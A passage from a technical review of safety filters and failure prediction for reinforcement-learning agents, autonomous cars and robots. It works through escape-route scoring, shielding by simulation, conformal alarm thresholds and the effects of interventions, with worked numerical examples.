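Either change alone brought most of the improvement. The exact CVaR can't improve a ranking, so the benefit of learning the whole distribution probably comes from more accurate networks. The rise from 0.66 to 0.79 is a 19% increase in AUC. The paper describes it as a 20% improvement in precision, but precision is a different measure, the share of flags that are correct.

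Both databases come from the same hospital, so this is not a test on outside data. Killian and colleagues make no causal claims about the treatments. They describe the work as a proof of concept that needs more thorough validation before it can be used, and say they had begun working with clinicians to apply it to healthcare problems. A randomised trial would show the causal effects of the treatments it compared, because doses would be assigned by chance rather than by how the patient looked.

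### Counting escape routes in traffic

Reachability shows whether at least one way out remains. A driver would also like to know when the ways out are disappearing. In 2024 Cui, Jha and colleagues, in *iPrism*, introduced a score for this, the Safety-Threat Indicator. It measures how many of a car's escape routes other road users have removed, where an escape route is any future path that avoids a collision:

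score of one vehicle = (routes without that vehicle − routes with everyone present) / routes on an empty road

combined score = (routes on an empty road − routes with everyone present) / routes on an empty road

The number of possible paths is infinite, so iPrism measures the space they cover. It simulates the car with many combinations of acceleration and steering, removes the paths that hit something or leave the road, and calculates the volume covered by the rest. Suppose this volume is 100 units on an empty road, 40 with all the traffic present and 65 if a certain lorry were absent. The lorry removes 25 of the 100 units, so it scores 0.25, and the traffic as a whole removes 60, so it scores 0.6. If the traffic as a whole scores 1, no safe path is left.

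The score can detect vehicles that simpler measures miss. In one real street scene, an oversized vehicle in the next lane stuck out into the car's lane. It scored 0.69 because it blocked many of the car's options, even though their paths didn't cross. But scores for individual vehicles can miss a threat that vehicles create together. If two vehicles block the same lane, removing either one alone frees no space, so both can score 0.

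Cui and colleagues generated 4,810 dangerous scenarios in a driving simulator, based on accident types that account for about 80% of accidents in the United States. They measured how long the risk score stayed above zero before each crash. The average was 3.69 s for iPrism and 0.83 s for time to collision, a common measure that divides the distance to a vehicle in the car's path by the closing speed. When a vehicle ahead slowed to a stop, time to collision did better, at 3.30 s compared with 2.22 s for iPrism.

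These lead times make iPrism look better than it is, for two reasons. First, Cui and colleagues calculated its score in this test from the paths that other vehicles later took, which a car on the road wouldn't know. Second, they counted any score above zero as a warning and did not count false alarms. In Argoverse, a dataset of ordinary driving, the median combined score was 0.09, so an alarm with a threshold of zero would sound at least half of the time.

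The stronger evidence comes from the part of iPrism that acts. Cui and colleagues trained a controller to brake when necessary, with a reward for keeping the combined score low, and tested it alongside an existing driving system. For this test it predicted other vehicles' paths by assuming that they kept their speed and rate of turn. Each scenario had 1,000 variations:

| Scenario | Crashes without help | Avoided with iPrism | Avoided with braking based on time to collision | Avoided by the same controller trained without the score |
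|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle overtakes, then cuts in | 519 | 252 | 0 | 3 |
| Vehicle ahead cuts in | 170 | 167 | 0 | 3 |
| Vehicle ahead slows to a stop | 118 | 103 | 108 | 102 |

The last column shows that the escape-route score accounted for nearly all of the benefit when vehicles cut in from the side, and almost none when the danger was straight ahead. In a fourth scenario, where a vehicle hit the car from behind, the controller avoided 282 of 770 crashes once it could also accelerate. Cui and colleagues calculated the remaining collision rates by subtracting avoided crashes from the original ones, so the rates would not include any new crashes that the controller caused in runs that had been safe.

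Calculating the score takes 0.61 s, which is too slow for a car that revises its plan every 0.1 to 0.3 s. The trained controller takes 0.012 s because it needs the score only during training and afterwards reacts directly to camera images. The score does not distinguish between an easy escape route and a dangerous one. It also relies on a single predicted path for each vehicle, so it can be wrong when a driver swerves without warning. A worst-case reachability calculation would account for that swerve, but it would also account for possible swerves by every other nearby vehicle, so in dense traffic it might classify no state as safe.

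## Simulating the consequences of an action before taking it

iPrism simulates many possible paths for a car, whichever one its driving policy would choose. A safety filter can also simulate the policy itself. Before each action, the filter starts a model of the system from the present state, applies the proposed action and lets the policy continue until H steps have passed. It repeats this many times, because chance events differ from run to run, and counts the runs that enter the failure set. If 70 of 1,000 runs do, the estimated risk is 7%. With a limit of 5%, the filter blocks the action and the fallback policy takes over.

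This kind of look-ahead doesn't need recorded failures, as long as a program can detect a failed state and the model can simulate how the system reaches it. It also stays up to date when engineers retrain the policy, because every forecast uses the current policy.

The result depends on which policy the filter simulates. The late-braking car 60 m from the wall will crash if it follows its own policy, so a filter that simulates that policy for 35 steps brakes immediately. Model predictive shielding instead simulates the proposed action followed by the fallback policy. If the car holds its speed for one more step and then brakes fully, it stops 18 m from the wall, so this filter lets it drive on until less than 42 m remains. Banerjee, Rahmani and colleagues point out that fallback policies ignore the task and often slow progress. Their version adds a local planner so that the system can make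 progress while staying safe.

### How many runs are enough?

The forecast is a failure rate in a sample, so it has a sampling error. Hoeffding's inequality, a general result about averages, gives a number of runs m that keeps the error within ε with probability 1 − δ:

m ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

Estimating the risk to within 0.05 with 99% confidence takes ln(200) / 0.005, or about 1,060, simulated runs, regardless of how long each run is or how many states the system has. Halving the error takes four times as many runs, and an error of 0.0001 takes about 265 million. These counts allow for the worst case, a true risk near 50%. If the true risk is about 1 in 10,000, tens of thousands of runs would be enough for an error of 0.0001, but that is still a lot of simulation before every action.

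These figures assume that the model is exact. *Approximate Model-Based Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2023) proves a version of the result for learned models, which needs four times as many runs, or about 4,240 in this example. It also requires that, in every state, the probability the model gives to any set of next states differs from the true one by at most ε divided by the number of steps. For 30 steps and ε = 0.05, that is less than 0.2 percentage points. Goodall and Belardinelli call this assumption quite strong, and suggest that in practice it may only have to hold in the states that matter for safety. Running more simulations can't test this assumption, because they all come from the same model.

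### Exact simulators and model checkers

In a video game, the filter can use the game itself as the model. *Approximate Shielding of Atari Agents for Safe Exploration* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2023) describes such a filter, which Giacobbe and colleagues built for Atari games. The filter reduced several kinds of violation by looking five steps ahead. In the worst case, it has to try every sequence of actions, and with 18 joystick actions there are about 1.9 million five-step sequences. Few systems outside games have an exact simulator.

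If engineers can list every state and transition probability, a probabilistic model checker such as PRISM can calculate the failure probability directly, without sampling. It uses the recursion from the three-state chain, but can choose the safest action at each step instead of following a fixed policy. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes software that automatically writes the PRISM model of a small grid world and calculates the risk of every action in every state. In one of its examples, the agent walks along a slippery cliff above lava. In another, an opponent chases the agent, and the calculation assumes that the opponent always makes the move that is worst for the agent.

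Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2025), in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, note that symbolic methods of this kind give formal guarantees but scale less well than learned ones. A grid world may have only a few hundred states to list, but nobody can list every image a car's camera might record.

### Learning the probabilities during training

Engineers may know which transitions are possible, such as a robot on a wet floor moving forward or slipping sideways, without knowing how likely each one is. In *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026) estimate these probabilities while the agent trains. They count the transitions that follow each action, turn the counts into probabilities or ranges of probabilities, and use PRISM to calculate a filter from them. By default they recalculate the filter every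 1,000 episodes.

Suppose the data imply that an action's risk is between 10% and 30%, and the limit is 20%. A pessimistic filter uses the upper figure and blocks the action, while an optimistic one uses the lower figure and allows it. In their main experiments, Brorholt and colleagues used a pessimistic filter that allowed an action if the best possible continuation would stay safe for 100 steps with at least 95% probability. If no action met that standard, the filter allowed any action within one percentage point of the safest.

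A pessimistic filter can prevent the agent from collecting the data that would correct the filter. At the start, the ranges are so wide that harmless actions look dangerous. If the filter blocks those actions, the agent never tries them and the ranges stay wide. Brorholt and colleagues therefore let the agent ignore the filter on 5% of its training steps and pick any action at random, which leaves those steps unprotected. In two of their five test environments, the agent missed better routes when its random actions had to stay within the filter's limits.

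One environment, called gravity, rewards the agent for visiting checkpoints near a gravity well without falling in. With no filter, the final policy was unsafe in 99.2% of episodes. The learned filter reduced this to about 4%, close to the 4.5% for a filter that had the true probabilities from the start. But not knowing the true probabilities reduced the agent's reward by more than half, from 19.9 to 8.3.

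Pessimism did not always make the agent safer. In a simulation where an aircraft had to avoid another plane, the final policy was unsafe in about 8% of episodes, above the filter's 5% limit. Brorholt and colleagues explain that the agent had found an imperfect route early and explored it thoroughly. The filter then kept the agent on that route because better routes with less data looked riskier.

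### Small permitted risks add up

Limiting the risk of each action doesn't limit the total risk of a sequence of actions. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with three stages. The last stage has an unavoidable 10% risk of failure, and in each of the first two, the policy can choose either a harmless action or one with a 10% risk. If the limit on total risk is 20%, one risky action is acceptable, because the total is then 1 − 0.9², or 19%, but two bring it to 27.1%. Whether the filter should allow a risky action in the second stage depends on what the policy did in the first, so a filter that considers only the present state can't enforce the limit without also blocking acceptable choices.

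A memory of the past doesn't always give a filter enough information either. Suppose a coin toss leads to one of two rooms, each with a safe door and a fatal one, and the limit is a 50% chance of death. A policy that takes the fatal door only after heads meets the limit, and so does one that takes it only after tails. A policy that takes it in both rooms always leads to death. After heads, the filter has no record of what the policy would have done after tails. If it allows the fatal door in both rooms, the risk can exceed the limit, and if it blocks the door in either room, it interferes with an acceptable policy. Heck and colleagues use an example like this to prove that no filter can enforce such a limit without interfering with some acceptable policy. A filter can always do both only when the acceptable risk is zero.

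One practical method is a filter that starts by allowing only the safest actions, then adds permissions one at a time from recorded behaviour. It adds a permission only if the worst policy it would then allow still meets the overall limit. In experiments, this filter allowed significantly more than other safe filters, but it can need a very large set of recordings.

### Look-ahead inside a neural world model

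For systems too complex to list state by state, a neural network can learn to simulate the future. Goodall and Belardinelli's approximate model-based shielding (AMBS) uses DreamerV3, a general learning method built around such a world model. Before each action in an Atari game, AMBS does the following:

1. The world model compresses the recent screen images into a short list of numbers called the latent state.
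2. From there, it simulates the proposed action and then the policy's later choices, for 15 steps in all. It does this 512 times.
3. A cost predictor estimates the cost of each simulated state. Its training target is zero for a safe state and a fixed amount C for a violation.
4. At the end of each run, two safety critics estimate the discounted cost still to come if the policy continues. The filter adds the lower estimate to the cost of the run.
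5. A run counts as safe if its total is below γᵀ⁻¹ × C, where γ is the discount factor. This is what a violation at the end of the full look-ahead of T = 30 steps would cost.
6. If at least 99% of the runs are safe, the action goes ahead. Otherwise the fallback policy chooses, after training in the same world model to minimise cost.

The critics let the filter account for dangers beyond the 15 simulated steps. Goodall and Belardinelli illustrate this with a robot in front of a conveyor belt that ends in a vat of acid. If the filter simulates only two steps, it lets the robot step onto the belt, and the robot then cannot get off. A critic can learn from experience that the belt is dangerous, so the filter can reject that step without simulating the whole ride.

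Adding a critic also makes the count less exact, because the critic estimates an average cost while the filter counts each run as either safe or unsafe. With a discount factor of 0.99, for example, the threshold in step 5 is about 0.75 × C. If a simulated run ended in a state with a 60% chance of immediate failure and no later danger, an accurate critic would estimate that state's cost at 0.6 × C. This is below the threshold, so the filter would count the run as entirely safe.

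Step 6 requires 99% of the runs to be safe, or at least 507 of the 512. This threshold is the 90% safety implied by an accepted risk of 10%, plus a 9-point margin for estimation error. With an exact model, Hoeffding's formula gives 99.95% confidence that the estimate is within 9 points of the true probability. The formula for learned models gives about 75% confidence, and only if the world model is as accurate as the proof requires.

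### Results in games and simulated robots

Goodall and Belardinelli trained agents on five Atari games for 10 million steps each. The table compares plain DreamerV3, DreamerV3 with AMBS, and DreamerV3 with a Lagrangian method (an adjustable penalty for violations):

| Game | Violations, plain | Violations, AMBS | Violations, Lagrangian | Best score, plain → AMBS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assault | 18,745 | 12,638 | 16,802 | 14,738 → 44,467 |
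| Double Dunk | 877,499 | 66,248 | 359,018 | 24 → 24 |
| Enduro | 167,933 | 132,147 | 174,217 | 2,369 → 2,367 |
| Kung-Fu Master | 427,476 | 10,936 | 567,559 | 97,000 → 117,200 |
| Seaquest | 73,641 | 40,147 | 64,679 | 4,860 → 145,550 |

AMBS reduced violations by 21% to 97% compared with plain DreamerV3. Each figure comes from a single training run, so some of the differences could be luck. On *Enduro*, two methods with no world model had fewer violations than AMBS. The agents still committed thousands of violations in every game, partly because the world model, the critics and the fallback policy start untrained.

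In these games, avoiding violations mostly helps the score. In *Leveraging Approximate Model-based Shielding for Probabilistic Safety Guarantees in Continuous Environments* (2024), Goodall and Belardinelli switched to Safety Gym, a set of simulated robot tasks where the fastest route to the goal can lead through a hazard. The original method produced erratic results there. They suspect that the policy kept steering towards the hazard while the filter kept braking, so the robot neither crossed the hazard nor went round it. So they also trained the policy to avoid predicted costs.

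Over five training runs on each of three tasks, the simplest version of this penalty led to between 43% and 63% fewer violations than the Lagrangian method. Average reward was 10% to 33% lower, although the confidence intervals for reward overlapped on two tasks. When Goodall and Belardinelli extended training on one task from 1 million to 10 million steps, the simple penalty appeared to become unstable. Two more complex penalties performed better, with rewards of 18.7 and 19.5 compared with 16.6 for the simple one.

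Researchers have since looked for other ways to combine learning with look-ahead. Brorholt and colleagues' adaptive filter keeps a model checker's exact calculation and learns only the probabilities. Ascari and colleagues avoid long simulations by training a critic to judge a whole course of action. *SafeDojo* (2026), which is for robots that act on images and written instructions, simulates the future as video and learns from data what counts as unsafe.

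### How far ahead to look

A short look-ahead is enough if failure soon follows the moment when it becomes unavoidable. Thomas and colleagues make this an explicit assumption: there is a number of steps H* within which every unrecoverable state leads to failure, whatever the system does. They use simulated runs to train the policy, not to check its actions, and give it a reward of −C at every step after a failure. If ordinary rewards lie between r_min and r_max, the best policy always chooses a safe action when one exists, provided that

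C > (r_max − r_min) / γ^H* − r_max.

With rewards between 0 and 1 and a discount factor γ of 0.99, the penalty C must exceed about 0.11 if failure follows within 10 steps, 1.7 if it can take 100 steps, and 151 if it can take 500. The penalty must be larger when failure can come later because later failures are discounted more.

The argument also assumes that someone can tell which states are failures and that taking the same action in the same state always leads to the same next state. A learned model must give a set of possible next states that always includes the true one, and the policy must plan for the worst state in that set. For states far from the data, the set may have to be so large that no action looks safe. In their experiments, Thomas and colleagues instead averaged over an ensemble of models. They found that planning for the worst model was too cautious and probably harmed exploration.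 With simulated runs of 10 steps, their method had fewer violations on four simulated robots than methods with no world model, and it earned a similar or better reward. The paper shows these results in plots and gives no counts.

The assumption suits a falling robot or a braking car. It doesn't suit a drone that has flown too far to get home on its battery, since it may stay in the air for another ten minutes. Brorholt and colleagues built a test, called crossroads, to show what happens in such a case. The agent chooses between two roads and then follows one for 100 steps. One road is safe, and the other earns more but can end in failure. They varied the look-ahead in this environment and in gravity:

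| Steps of look-ahead | Crossroads: reward | Crossroads: unsafe episodes | Gravity: reward | Gravity: unsafe episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 9.57 | 40.1% | 24.61 | 47.1% |
| 50 | 9.57 | 40.1% | 19.36 | 13.2% |
| 75 | 9.57 | 40.1% | 13.55 | 6.9% |
| 100 | 5.12 | 0% | 8.27 | 4.0% |
| 200 | 5.12 | 0% | 1.24 | 1.5% |

In the crossroads environment, a filter with a look-ahead of 75 steps was no safer than no filter. Most of the danger on the risky road must come late, because if it were spread evenly, 75 steps would include a failure risk of about 32%, far above the 5% limit. In the gravity environment, a longer look-ahead steadily improved safety but took away nearly all the reward.

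Looking further ahead also makes a learned model more likely to make a mistake along the way. If it predicts each step correctly 99% of the time and its errors are independent, it has an 86% chance of getting all of 15 steps right (0.99¹⁵) and a 61% chance for 50 steps. Real errors are often not independent. A model might be right at every step in 99% of situations and wrong at every step in the rest, and then 99% of its simulations would be right however long they were. One wrong prediction may also make later errors more likely, by taking the model into states it has no data for.

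Errors also grow as the simulation runs longer. Suppose the brakes slow the simulated car by 5 m/s every second, but slow the real car by only 4.5 m/s. After one step of 0.1 s, the predicted position is wrong by 2.5 mm, which an engineer checking one-step predictions would hardly notice. After 4 s, it is wrong by 4 m. The simulated car stops after 40 m, while the real one travels more than 44 m before stopping.

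### Steering a fusion plasma

In a tokamak, a ring-shaped fusion reactor, magnetic fields confine a very hot gas called a plasma. Higher pressure produces more fusion energy but can also make the magnetic field tear and reconnect. This tearing instability is the leading cause of disruptions, in which the reactor suddenly loses the plasma. *Avoiding fusion plasma tearing instability with deep reinforcement learning* (Seo, Kim et al., 2024) used a neural network to forecast the likelihood of tearing from sensor readings and control settings, then trained a controller on these forecasts. The controller received a reward for high pressure as long as the predicted likelihood stayed below a threshold, and a penalty when it rose above.

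In tests on DIII-D, a tokamak in San Diego, the controller adjusted the heating power and the shape of the plasma. It kept the predicted likelihood of tearing below the threshold even in conditions that favour tearing. Like iPrism's controller, it needed the simulation for training and then reacted directly to measurements. Unlike most of the other methods here, it was tested on real equipment. But its success was measured partly by the model's own predictions. The network had also learned from earlier experiments on the same machine, and a larger reactor could behave differently.

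### When the real system changes

A filter's guarantee applies only to what happens in its model. If the car's world model was learned from dry roads and the car drives onto ice, all 1,060 simulated runs can end in a safe stop just before a real crash. The filter then estimates the risk as zero, with an error of at most 0.05 and 99% confidence. That confidence level covers only sampling error, so the filter needs a separate way to detect that its model no longer fits.

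A filter that keeps learning will eventually detect the change, but it can be slow to do so if it gives old and new data equal weight. Suppose it has recorded 10,000 uses of an action with 100 slips, a rate of 1%, and the true rate then jumps to 20%. After another 1,000 uses, with about 200 slips, its estimate is only 2.7%. The estimate reaches 5% about 2,670 uses after the jump, following over 500 new slips. Brorholt and colleagues assume that the environment stays the same, so they didn't test such a change.

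*Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* (Jin, Krasowski and Vanneaux, 2025) reports more encouraging results with a filter that simulates several safe actions and prefers those that lead to better rewards later. In grid worlds, the filter coped with differences between simulation and reality without further training, and even a short look-ahead could be enough to find the best path. But its safety guarantee depends on a simulation that designers know to be safe, which for the car would mean planning every stop as if the road were icy.

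## Choosing when a prediction should raise an alarm

A risk model outputs a number, such as a 7% chance of failure, and engineers have to decide how high that number should be to trigger a warning or an override. The right threshold depends on how accurate the model is, how rare failures are, and what happens after an alarm.

### Checking calibration

When a calibrated risk model gives states a 20% risk, about 20% of them lead to failure within the horizon. To check calibration, engineers run the model on recordings kept out of training and sort its predictions into bins, such as 0 to 10% and 10 to 20%. They compare the average prediction in each bin with the share of the bin's states that led to failure. The expected calibration error is the average size of the gap between these two values, weighted by the number of predictions in each bin.

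The expected calibration error is an average, so it can hide the errors that matter most. Suppose 900 predictions average 2%, and 2% of those states lead to failure. Another 100 predictions average 60%, but only 30% of those states lead to failure. The expected calibration error is 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 30 = 3 percentage points, although the model predicts twice the actual risk in the states where it would raise an alarm.

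A model can also rank states well and still be badly calibrated. In *The Intervention Paradox*, Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) trained a critic to predict whether a language-model agent, a program that carries out tasks in steps, would fail. For agents based on GLM-4.7, the critic's AUC was 0.966, close to perfect separation, but its calibration error was 0.355. Temperature scaling, which divides the log-odds of every prediction by a constant fitted on held-out data, reduced the error to 0.150 without changing the ranking. The constant was 8.81, which turns a prediction of 99% into about 63%.

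### One real alarm in 106

Suppose that 1 in 10,000 checks precedes a failure, and that the model raises an alarm in 95% of those checks and in 1% of the safe ones. In a million checks, 100 precede a failure, and the model catches 95 of them. It also raises 9,999 false alarms in the other 999,900 checks. Only 95 of the 10,094 alarms, or about 1 in 106, are real.

An alarm from this model is still informative, because it raises the estimated risk from 0.01% to 0.94%. But with one check a minute, an operator would get about 15 alarms a day, and only about one a week would be real. An operator who has investigated a hundred alarms and found nothing may well respond slowly to the next. For half the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 1 in 100 safe checks to about 1 in 10,500. Requiring two alarms in a row would nearly achieve this if the errors were independent. But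 errors are seldom independent, because consecutive states look alike, so a model that is wrong about one is likely to be wrong about the next.

An automatic override can have more false alarms than a system that alerts people, who tire of them, if each intervention does little harm. This one would intervene unnecessarily about 105 times for every real alarm. If it intervenes by braking hard, and more than 1 in 105 unnecessary interventions causes a crash, it will cause more crashes than it can prevent.

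Vasudev and colleagues give the general rule. Let p be the failure rate without interventions, r the share of failing runs that interventions rescue, and d the share of successful runs that they ruin. Interventions help only if

p > d / (r + d).

They tested this by letting the critic undo an agent's last action or send it a warning. The critic had an AUC of 0.94 across all the agents, but its interventions lowered the success rate of agents based on MiniMax-M2.1 from 64% to between 35% and 39% on a set of research questions. Agents based on another model failed about 89% of the time in a simulated household. A 50-task pilot there gave r = 12% and d = 56%, which put the threshold at 82%. The failure rate was above the threshold, so the rule predicted a benefit. On the full set of 202 tasks, the best intervention raised the success rate from 5.8% to 8.6%. A small pilot can therefore show whether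 to use interventions at all.

### Trading accuracy for time

Lowering the alarm threshold triggers alarms earlier but also produces more false ones. Reporting only the detection time can therefore be misleading. *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) points out that a detector can achieve a low detection time by raising an alarm at the start of every run. The three alarm rules that Zolfagharian and colleagues tried in SMARLA each balanced early alarms against false ones differently.

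Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ActProbe*, measured both sides of it. Their detector monitors generative robot policies, which are large neural networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into a short sequence of planned actions. The robot carries out the first part of the plan, then the policy makes a new one that overlaps with the old. ActProbe calculates two numbers from these plans:

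- The temporal consistency error is the average squared difference between the old and new plans where they overlap. If the old plan moves the hand 3 cm and then 4 cm, and the new one moves it 3 cm and then 6 cm, the error is (0² + 2²) / 2 = 2.
- The action chunk magnitude is the overall size of the planned actions, calculated as the square root of the sum of their squares. Unusually large corrections often come before a failure.

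A small recurrent network, which carries a memory from step to step, receives these two numbers and the elapsed time. A description of the task sets the network's initial memory. The network has about 24,000 parameters and outputs a probability of failure. An alarm sounds when the highest probability so far in the run passes a threshold. ActProbe works without camera images or access to the policy's internals, and a prediction takes about 3 ms.

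Huang and colleagues tested ActProbe with four robot policies on two sets of simulated household and tabletop tasks. They varied the threshold and plotted detection time against the F1 score, which combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of failures detected. ActProbe's curve covered an area 12.7% larger on average than those of earlier detectors. On tasks missing from the training data, ActProbe's AUC, calculated from the first quarter of each run, averaged 73.8%. This was 9 points above SAFE-MLP, the strongest earlier detector overall, which reads the policy's internal activity. On familiar tasks, ActProbe led by only about 1 point.

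ActProbe's 9-point lead depends on comparing it with the same detector on every set of unfamiliar tasks. Against the best earlier detector for each set, it led by 0.7 to 6.2 points. The elapsed-time input may also help for the wrong reason. Failed runs usually continue until the time limit, so their first quarter is longer than that of successful runs.

A test on a real humanoid robot was less encouraging. Huang and colleagues replayed recordings of two tasks, picking up a pear and picking up a milk carton, with 12 trials each. ActProbe was right in 6 of the pear trials and 5 of the milk carton trials, compared with 2 and 3 for SAFE-MLP. Neither method beat the better of two simple rules, always raising an alarm or never raising one, since one of these must be right in at least 6 of any 12 trials. The threshold for this test came entirely from simulated runs, with no guarantee that it would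 suit the real robot.

### Conformal prediction

ActProbe sets its threshold with conformal prediction, a statistical method that limits the false-alarm rate without assuming anything about how the scores are distributed. Engineers collect successful runs that played no part in training and record the highest risk score in each one. With n runs and an acceptable error rate ε, they sort these scores from lowest to highest and use the one at position

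k = (n + 1) × (1 − ε), rounded up.

With 99 runs and a 5% error rate, k is 100 × 0.95 = 95, so the threshold is the 95th smallest score. If a new successful run is like the other 99, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. It exceeds the threshold only if it takes one of the top five places, so the chance of a false alarm is 5%.

The "+ 1" in the formula matters when there are few runs. With 20 runs, the formula selects the largest score. Taking the 19th score instead, because 19 is 95% of 20, would give a false-alarm rate of 2/21, or 9.5%. *Robot-WATCHDOG* (2026) describes a detector that omits this correction, so it treats the detector's error rate as approximate. With fewer than 19 runs, no finite threshold can guarantee a false-alarm rate of at most 5%.

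Setting the threshold from the highest score of each run gives a guarantee for the whole run. This matters because a 1% false-alarm rate per check would produce at least one false alarm in 95% of 300-step runs if the errors were independent. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) states the guarantee as a limit on the chance of a false alarm at any point in a new successful run. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) calls such a constant threshold simple but conservative. *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (2025) instead uses a threshold that changes during the run, so a score that is normal during a difficult grasp can still raise an alarm at an easier moment.

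The 5% is an average over all the sets of calibration runs that engineers might have collected. *Who Moved My Distribution?* (Binny and Dixit, 2025) gives a formula for the guarantee that one particular set provides. With 99 runs, about one set in ten leads to a false-alarm rate of 8% or more, and about one in a hundred leads to a rate above 11%.

The guarantee also doesn't limit how many failures the detector misses. A detector that produced random scores would meet the 5% limit on false alarms but miss 95% of failures. When failures are rare, most alarms can be false even if the detector catches every failure. If one run in 10,000 fails, a 5% false-alarm rate means that only about 1 alarm in 500 is real.

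All of this assumes exchangeability, meaning that the calibration runs and the new run were equally likely to come in any order. Independent runs under the same conditions meet this assumption. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026) warns that robot data often don't, because measurements close together in time are related, and hardware wear or sensor drift changes the data. Its conformal guarantees therefore do not strictly hold once the robot is in use.

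### Shielding when perception is uncertain

A safety filter can also be wrong because it misjudges the present state. Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, address this for an aircraft that uses a camera to follow the centre line of a taxiway. They divide the aircraft's position into five bands and its heading into three, which gives 15 states. A neural network estimates the state from each image. Conformal prediction turns that estimate into a set of states that contains the true one with a chosen probability, such as 95%.

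The filter allows an action only if it is acceptable in every state in the set. Suppose an image could show the aircraft near the left edge or on the centre line. Turning left is acceptable from the centre but not from the edge, so the filter blocks the turn. For each state, a model checker calculates the lowest achievable probability of failing within five steps after the action. The action is acceptable if this probability does not exceed a limit, which was between 10% and 30% in the experiments.

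Scarbro and colleagues tested the method with 5,500 images from a simulated wheeled robot that stood in for the aircraft. The conformal filter generally made failure less likely than a filter that used only the network's single best estimate. With 95% sets, the aircraft was also more likely to complete its run in some settings. With 99% or 99.5% sets, it failed less often, but the sets were so large that the filter often could not allow any action. Scarbro and colleagues call such states "stuck". They did not model what would happen next, though the aircraft could stop, take another picture or call a person.

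The guarantee applies to each image separately, so it is much weaker over a whole run. If errors were independent, the chance that every set contained the true state over 30 steps would be 0.95³⁰, or 21%. Scarbro and colleagues also prove an upper limit on the total risk, but the proof assumes that perception is perfect and that the aircraft never gets stuck. Even with the strictest setting, this limit is a 96% chance of failure over 30 steps.

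The calibration images came from random positions on the taxiway, but an aircraft using the filter visits some positions much more often than others. Scarbro and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee they want would need images collected with the filter on. They propose collecting such images and recalibrating repeatedly, but leave this to future work.

### Room for the fallback policy

An alarm is useful only if the fallback policy still has time to work. The braking car's filter has to act when less than 42 m remains. If, to reduce false alarms, the filter waits for three alarms in a row, the car travels another 4 m while it waits, so the first alarm must sound with 46 m left.

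For some machines, stopping is a sufficient response to an alarm. *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (2026) describes a robot arm with deliberate faults, such as a force pushing its hand or motion commands rotated by 90°. With no monitor or protective stop, 83 of 180 faulty runs left the safe set. The protective stop sets the motion command to zero and locks the joints, abandoning the task for safety. A walking robot can't do this mid-stride without falling.

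If the alarm comes too late for any action to prevent failure, the filter still has to choose one. Ju and colleagues' filter looks for the smallest change that satisfies its safety rule, and such a rule gives no answer when no action satisfies it. Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *FAITH*, train a filter to minimise

(size of the correction)² + λ × (predicted harm above the limit).

The predicted harm is the worst violation expected later, and its weight, λ, is large. If a safe action is available, the filter stays close to the action the policy proposed. Otherwise the harm term dominates, and the filter chooses the least harmful action. In one task, a humanoid robot had to keep its balance and stay clear of a person. It did both after a light push, but after a strong push it fell, though away from the person. In a walking task, the robot with the filter stayed safe 99.95% of the time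 and earned 97% of the reward it earned without one. Zhang and colleagues stress that the learned harm score is an estimate and does not certify safety.

### Interventions change the data

When a filter prevents a failure, the alarm looks false and the dangerous state gets a safe label, as with the robot that recovers from a stumble. To measure the filter's effect, engineers need to compare runs with and without it, as Vasudev and colleagues did.

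Interventions also change which states the system visits and how others respond. Binny and Dixit studied this with simulated vehicles that predict each other's paths. They used conformal prediction to set a safety distance large enough to cover the prediction errors in recorded encounters. But those vehicles had not been keeping this distance, and once they did, their movements changed and the old error rates no longer applied. Binny and Dixit compared calibrating once with recalibrating in four rounds, each time on data from the latest controller:

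| | Calibrated once | Recalibrated | Recalibrated and predictor retrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two vehicles: prediction misses (target 15%) | 0.3% | 12.4% | 4.1% |
| Two vehicles: successful trips | 90.5% | 96.5% | 97.0% |
| Three vehicles: prediction misses (target 10%) | 40.4% | 11.0% | 7.1% |
| Three vehicles: successful trips | 88.5% | 87.5% | 97.0% |

Calibrating once made the controller far too cautious with two vehicles, which sometimes blocked each other, and not nearly cautious enough with three. Recalibrating used the same total number of recordings, but to collect them engineers had to run each new controller, including early versions with the wrong safety distance.

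The safety distance may never settle, even with repeated recalibration. Suppose that increasing it by 10 cm changes the vehicles' behaviour so that the next calibration changes the distance by 5 cm, the one after that by 2.5 cm, and so on. The distance then converges, but it would never converge if each change were larger than the last. Binny and Dixit prove convergence only when the changes shrink. When they continued past four rounds with three vehicles and no retraining, the distances began to change again.

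Engineers can instead allow for the change in advance. *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (2026) carries a guarantee over to a new policy by calculating the largest shift in the data that the update could cause, which makes the threshold more cautious. Engineers can also give more weight to calibration runs that resemble what the new policy will do, but *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) notes that these weights are hard to calculate when the data have many dimensions.

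Huang and colleagues dealt with the same problem when they used ActProbe during training. They fine-tuned a robot policy to handle a bottle of salad dressing, ending a run early when ActProbe predicted failure with high confidence. The policy reached the standard method's final success rate with 2.9 times fewer simulator steps. Part of this gain may have come from another change, starting a new run immediately after each success instead of waiting for the time limit. Because the policy kept improving, they retrained ActProbe from scratch and reset its threshold at every policy update. They also kept 200 runs of the original policy in ActProbe's training data so that it always had enough complete failed runs to learn from.

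### Training with the filter in place

If the filter is on throughout training, the policy and the risk model learn from the states that will occur in use. In *Safety Filtering While Training*, Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024) tested this on a simulated drone that had to fly a figure of eight within limits on position, speed and tilt. They filtered every action during training, penalised the policy for each correction and started every run from a state from which the filter could keep the drone safe.

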